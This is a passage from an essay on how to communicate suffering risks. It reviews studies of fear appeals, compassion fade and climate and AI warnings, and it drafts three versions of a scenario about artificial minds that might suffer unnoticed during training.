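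S-risks can also sound like hell. Pascal considered the argument that people should obey religious commands even if they think God is unlikely to exist, because hell would be so terrible. Daniel denied that he was making this kind of argument. He said that worries about s-risks rest on scientific theories and evidence, and that the probability has to be high enough to matter. A graphic account of torment works against this defence, because the worse the outcome seems, the less attention readers may pay to its probability.

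### Frightening messages and feasible actions

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by emphasising the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. An old theory predicts that moderate fear will motivate people but that a very frightening message will make them avoid the subject or disparage the source. Advocates who worry that graphic descriptions will alienate readers are making a similar prediction.

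*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages had a small average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction they recommended. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had seen the frightening message would show the more favourable response about 58 times in 100.

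The effect was larger when the message assured people that they could do what it recommended, or that doing so would work. The average effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples with such an assurance and 0.21 in the 154 without one. Messages without it did not backfire. The effect was also about twice as large for something people did only once, such as getting vaccinated, as for a habit they had to keep up.

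To test whether too much fear is harmful, Tannenbaum and colleagues used only studies with at least three levels of fear, so that "moderate" had a clear meaning. Across 21 samples, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, with an average difference of −0.05. The margin of error was wide, from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. Pictures and videos were also no more effective than text, with an average effect of 0.20 against 0.36 for text, though the margins of error overlap.

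A writer who has conveyed that something is serious therefore seems to gain little by making it more frightening. This supports restraint because the additional detail appears to be useless, whereas EAF's reason for restraint is that such detail could be dangerous.

Results vary widely around the average. In one study from the 1960s, smokers who saw the more frightening message scored more than one and a half standard deviations worse on behaviour than the comparison group. Earlier reviews also reached different conclusions, and at least one found that fear appeals had negative effects. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but this doesn't mean that every message helped.

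Their results are also less encouraging for messages that don't concern the reader personally. In one of the studies, on breast cancer, a general message told women that one in fourteen of them would get the disease, and a personal one added, "You also run that risk!" When messages stressed only the severity of the harm, attitudes and intentions improved, but the effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When messages stressed both severity and personal danger, behaviour clearly improved as well. Most s-risk messages can stress only severity, because the reader will probably be dead long before the suffering begins.

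### Compassion for one victim and for many

Readers who aren't in danger themselves might still act out of compassion. Charities often show donors a single child because people sometimes feel and give less when there are more victims. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) call this decline in feeling and helping "compassion fade" in their paper *Compassion Fade*. If the effect is general, s-risks are an especially hard cause to promote because they are defined by their scale.

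Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, proposed that people feel less compassion for large groups because they expect the group's needs to overwhelm them, and suppress their feelings in advance. Another explanation is that large numbers fail to arouse emotion. In the paper's first experiment, 120 participants read about either one child or eight children in Darfur. Those who expected to be asked for a donation afterwards felt more compassion for one child than for eight, while the others felt more for eight. Participants seemed to hold back their compassion only when they might be asked for money.

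This finding did not hold up when Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the experiment online with 1,177 Americans and the original materials. It would have been useful to s-risk advocates, since it suggested that readers turn cold when they feel a demand coming. In the repeat, participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request. They also felt worse after seeing eight. However, they did not offer significantly more for eight when asked how much of an imaginary 25 dollars they would donate.

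The replication does not show conclusively that the original idea was wrong. More than half of the participants who had heard nothing about a donation expected a request anyway, probably because pictures of starving children look like a charity appeal. Hagman and colleagues therefore also compared people by what they said they had expected, and did not find the original pattern. Slovic and Västfjäll, who favour the rival explanation that people have a limited capacity for feeling, co-wrote the replication. But the results did not support their explanation either, since compassion rose with the number of victims.

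Hagman and colleagues note that earlier studies of the effect found moderate drops in compassion, no difference, or small increases, so advocates cannot assume that mentioning large numbers makes people care less. Larger numbers don't seem to make people care much more either. Eight children aroused only slightly more compassion than one, and the number of children accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings. In the population ethics experiments by Caviola and colleagues, people likewise noticed differences in intensity but did not multiply by the number of people affected. Experiments with eight children can't show how readers respond to 10^25 unhappy minds, but it would be surprising if so large a number made them care much more.

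### Warnings about the climate and about AI

Climate change is a closer comparison to s-risks than smoking is, because most of its victims are other people, many of them not yet born. Feinberg and Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire warnings can backfire by threatening people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. To protect that belief, people deny or discount the problem, and then become less willing to act on it.

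They tested this in two experiments. The first involved 97 Berkeley undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students rated how just they thought the world was, then read a news article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. The second had 45 online participants, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. These participants unscrambled sentences that nudged them towards or away from the belief that justice prevails.

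Ten years later, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) returned to the question in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*. They describe the original finding more precisely, saying that among people who strongly believed in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when they offered no solution and reduced it when they did. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern. Willer and colleagues add that psychologists disagree about whether dire and solvable messages interact in this way.

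If Feinberg and Willer are right, s-risks should provoke even more denial than global warming, because few ideas are harder to reconcile with a just world than innocent beings suffering for ages without anyone noticing. But the evidence is thin. About 48 students read each version of the article, and the effect appeared only among those who believed more strongly in a just world. Cameron and Payne had about 30 participants per group, and their result disappeared when others repeated the study with nearly ten times as many people. The large meta-analysis deserves more weight, and it did not find that frightening messages backfire when they offer no solutions.

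A much larger climate experiment shows that whether vivid descriptions help also depends on what the writer wants readers to do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One of them used alarming information to arouse negative emotions, a style that critics call "doom and gloom". It increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12 per cent, more than any other intervention. Even the most effective interventions for climate belief and policy support raised them by only 2 or 3 per cent. None of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several made them do less.

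More sharing is good for climate campaigners but might not be for s-risk advocates. EAF worried about people repeating ideas badly, and this is likely to happen when a message makes people eager to share it but no more willing to make an effort. Vivid s-risk writing could reach many more people and produce hardly any more researchers or donors.

People can take in a speculative warning about AI without losing interest in its other problems, contrary to critics' fears. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in *PNAS* in 2025 on three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which concerned them much more throughout. Because headlines are short, the experiments provide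 little evidence about how people would respond to detailed descriptions of suffering.

### Advice from people who warned of the worst

Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, interviewed 44 specialists from 11 countries about biological disasters that could threaten the human species. They also studied how scientists had raised the alarm about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. The study was not an experiment, so it shows what people with experience of warning about extreme catastrophes believe works, but not whether it does.

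They found that people put off acting on a danger that seems rare, far in the future or likely to strike someone else. Events often did more than arguments to change their minds. The anthrax letters of 2001 made bioterrorism real to policymakers who had resisted public health experts' warnings, and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy did something similar for climate change. S-risks are remote in all these respects, and advocates can't reasonably wait for a small one to happen to persuade people.

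Schoch-Spana and colleagues recommend making the risk tangible by linking it to something the audience already knows. They suggest saying "pandemic" instead of "global catastrophic biological risk", a technical term that some interviewees thought awkward and hard to translate. They advise advocates to describe possible solutions so that people don't become fatalistic, and to mention the everyday benefits of preparing. They also recommend moderate scenarios that seem grave but manageable over "radical extremes".

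Most of this is easy to adapt. Factory farming can replace the pandemic as a familiar example, and research on bargaining between AI systems would be useful even if s-risks never became a threat. The advice to avoid extremes is harder to follow, because people who work on s-risks deliberately focus on them. Daniel thought a small number of very bad outcomes probably account for most of the expected suffering. A writer who sticks to moderate scenarios may be easier to believe but will leave out the reason for giving the subject priority.

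One interviewee made a similar objection about pandemics. Most of the experts thought that preparing for ordinary outbreaks would also build the capacity to handle an extreme one. This interviewee was in the minority who disagreed, and contrasted preparing for a rainy day in Florida with preparing for a major hurricane. The interviewee warned that making a global catastrophe sound routine would deprive it of the planning and resources it deserved.

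### What carries over to s-risks

Of these findings, the value of offering a feasible action probably applies best to suffering risks, but which actions are feasible depends on the reader. A machine-learning researcher who hears about spiteful AI systems can apply for a fellowship or run an experiment. A donor can give money, a one-time act of the kind that frightening messages encourage most. A teenager who comes across a description of endless torment on social media can do almost nothing. The same passage could therefore be useful in a research seminar but merely distressing elsewhere.

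The experiments do not settle whether vivid writing causes despair, because most of them did not measure it. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined measures of whether people moved towards the recommended behaviour, and in about four in five of the samples these were taken on the day people saw the message. S-risk advocates worry about the effects on people who think about the subject for months or years. A short-lived fright can lead someone to book a vaccination the same day, but it will not keep them doing research for years.

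The fear that graphic texts will prompt rash action is even harder to test. Suppose one reader in 10,000 would respond to such a text by contemplating something terrible. An experiment with 1,000 readers would include no such reader about nine times in ten, and the average response could look excellent. EAF was concerned about these rare readers, while the psychologists measured typical responses, so their conclusions don't contradict each other.

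Good average results cannot prove that a vivid text is safe, but no experiment supports the claim that graphic detail would set off a dangerous reader. EAF describes this reader as someone who follows explicit arguments to their conclusion and acts on them alone. An abstract calculation that the future has negative value might influence him more than any story about Greta.

Advocates could test the ordinary effects cheaply by giving people more and less vivid versions of the same scenario. They could then ask how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, what people could do about it and whether they would prefer that humanity had no future. They would need about 190 people for each version to detect an effect as large as the average in the fear-appeal studies. The answers would show whether vividness distorts estimates of probability and whether it makes extinction more attractive to ordinary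 readers.

### One scenario in three versions

The invented scenario below could be used for such a test. It develops Daniel's case of artificial minds that cannot tell anyone they are suffering. In the question session, he added that developers train many AI systems with reward signals, and that something resembling suffering might serve a similar purpose in later systems, as pain does in animals. He did not think that present systems suffer to any large extent.

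The shortest version gives only the scale:

> Advanced AI could lead to astronomical amounts of suffering.

A claim this vague will upset hardly anyone and is hard to sensationalise. But readers don't learn from it who would suffer or why, so they will either ignore it or imagine something from a film they have seen. It also includes no mechanism they could dispute and nothing they could do about the risk.

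The next version explains the cause:

> Companies may one day run billions of artificial minds and train them with signals for success and failure. If these minds can suffer but cannot say so, their owners may never notice and will keep copying the minds that work best. Developers could reduce this risk by testing for signs of suffering before copying them.

Readers can now see that nobody needs to be cruel for this to happen, and they can argue with each step. A sceptic might deny that training signals could ever hurt, or doubt that any test could detect suffering in a mind so unlike ours. The words "may" and "if" make the uncertainty clear, and the last sentence describes a feasible precaution. But the paragraph gives no sense of what the suffering would feel like, so a reader could finish it thinking of suffering as a technical defect, like overheating.

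The last version adds one of the minds, just before the sentence about testing:

> Imagine one of them sorting parcels in a simulated warehouse, where every mistake brings a distress it has no word for. It cannot rest, and it does not know whether the work will ever end. The engineer who checks on it each morning sees fewer errors than the day before and makes another thousand copies.

These sentences contain no injury or cruelty, but they make it much harder to forget that somebody is having the experience. They also bring back the problems of fiction. The warehouse and the engineer make the scenario less likely than the general risk, and a reader who remembers only the warehouse may object that companies will never build one. Other readers may pity the single mind and forget the billions. A caveat that this exact case will probably never happen would help with the first problem. Placing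 the passage here also means that the reader finishes on something developers could do rather than the image of another thousand copies.

Whether the warehouse is worth its drawbacks depends on what the reader has to decide. An engineer deciding whether to build a test for suffering needs to understand the mechanism, and the parcels add nothing to that. But Ingrid and Paul have to decide how much happiness could make up for extreme suffering. That judgement depends on what the suffering is like, which the version without the warehouse leaves out.
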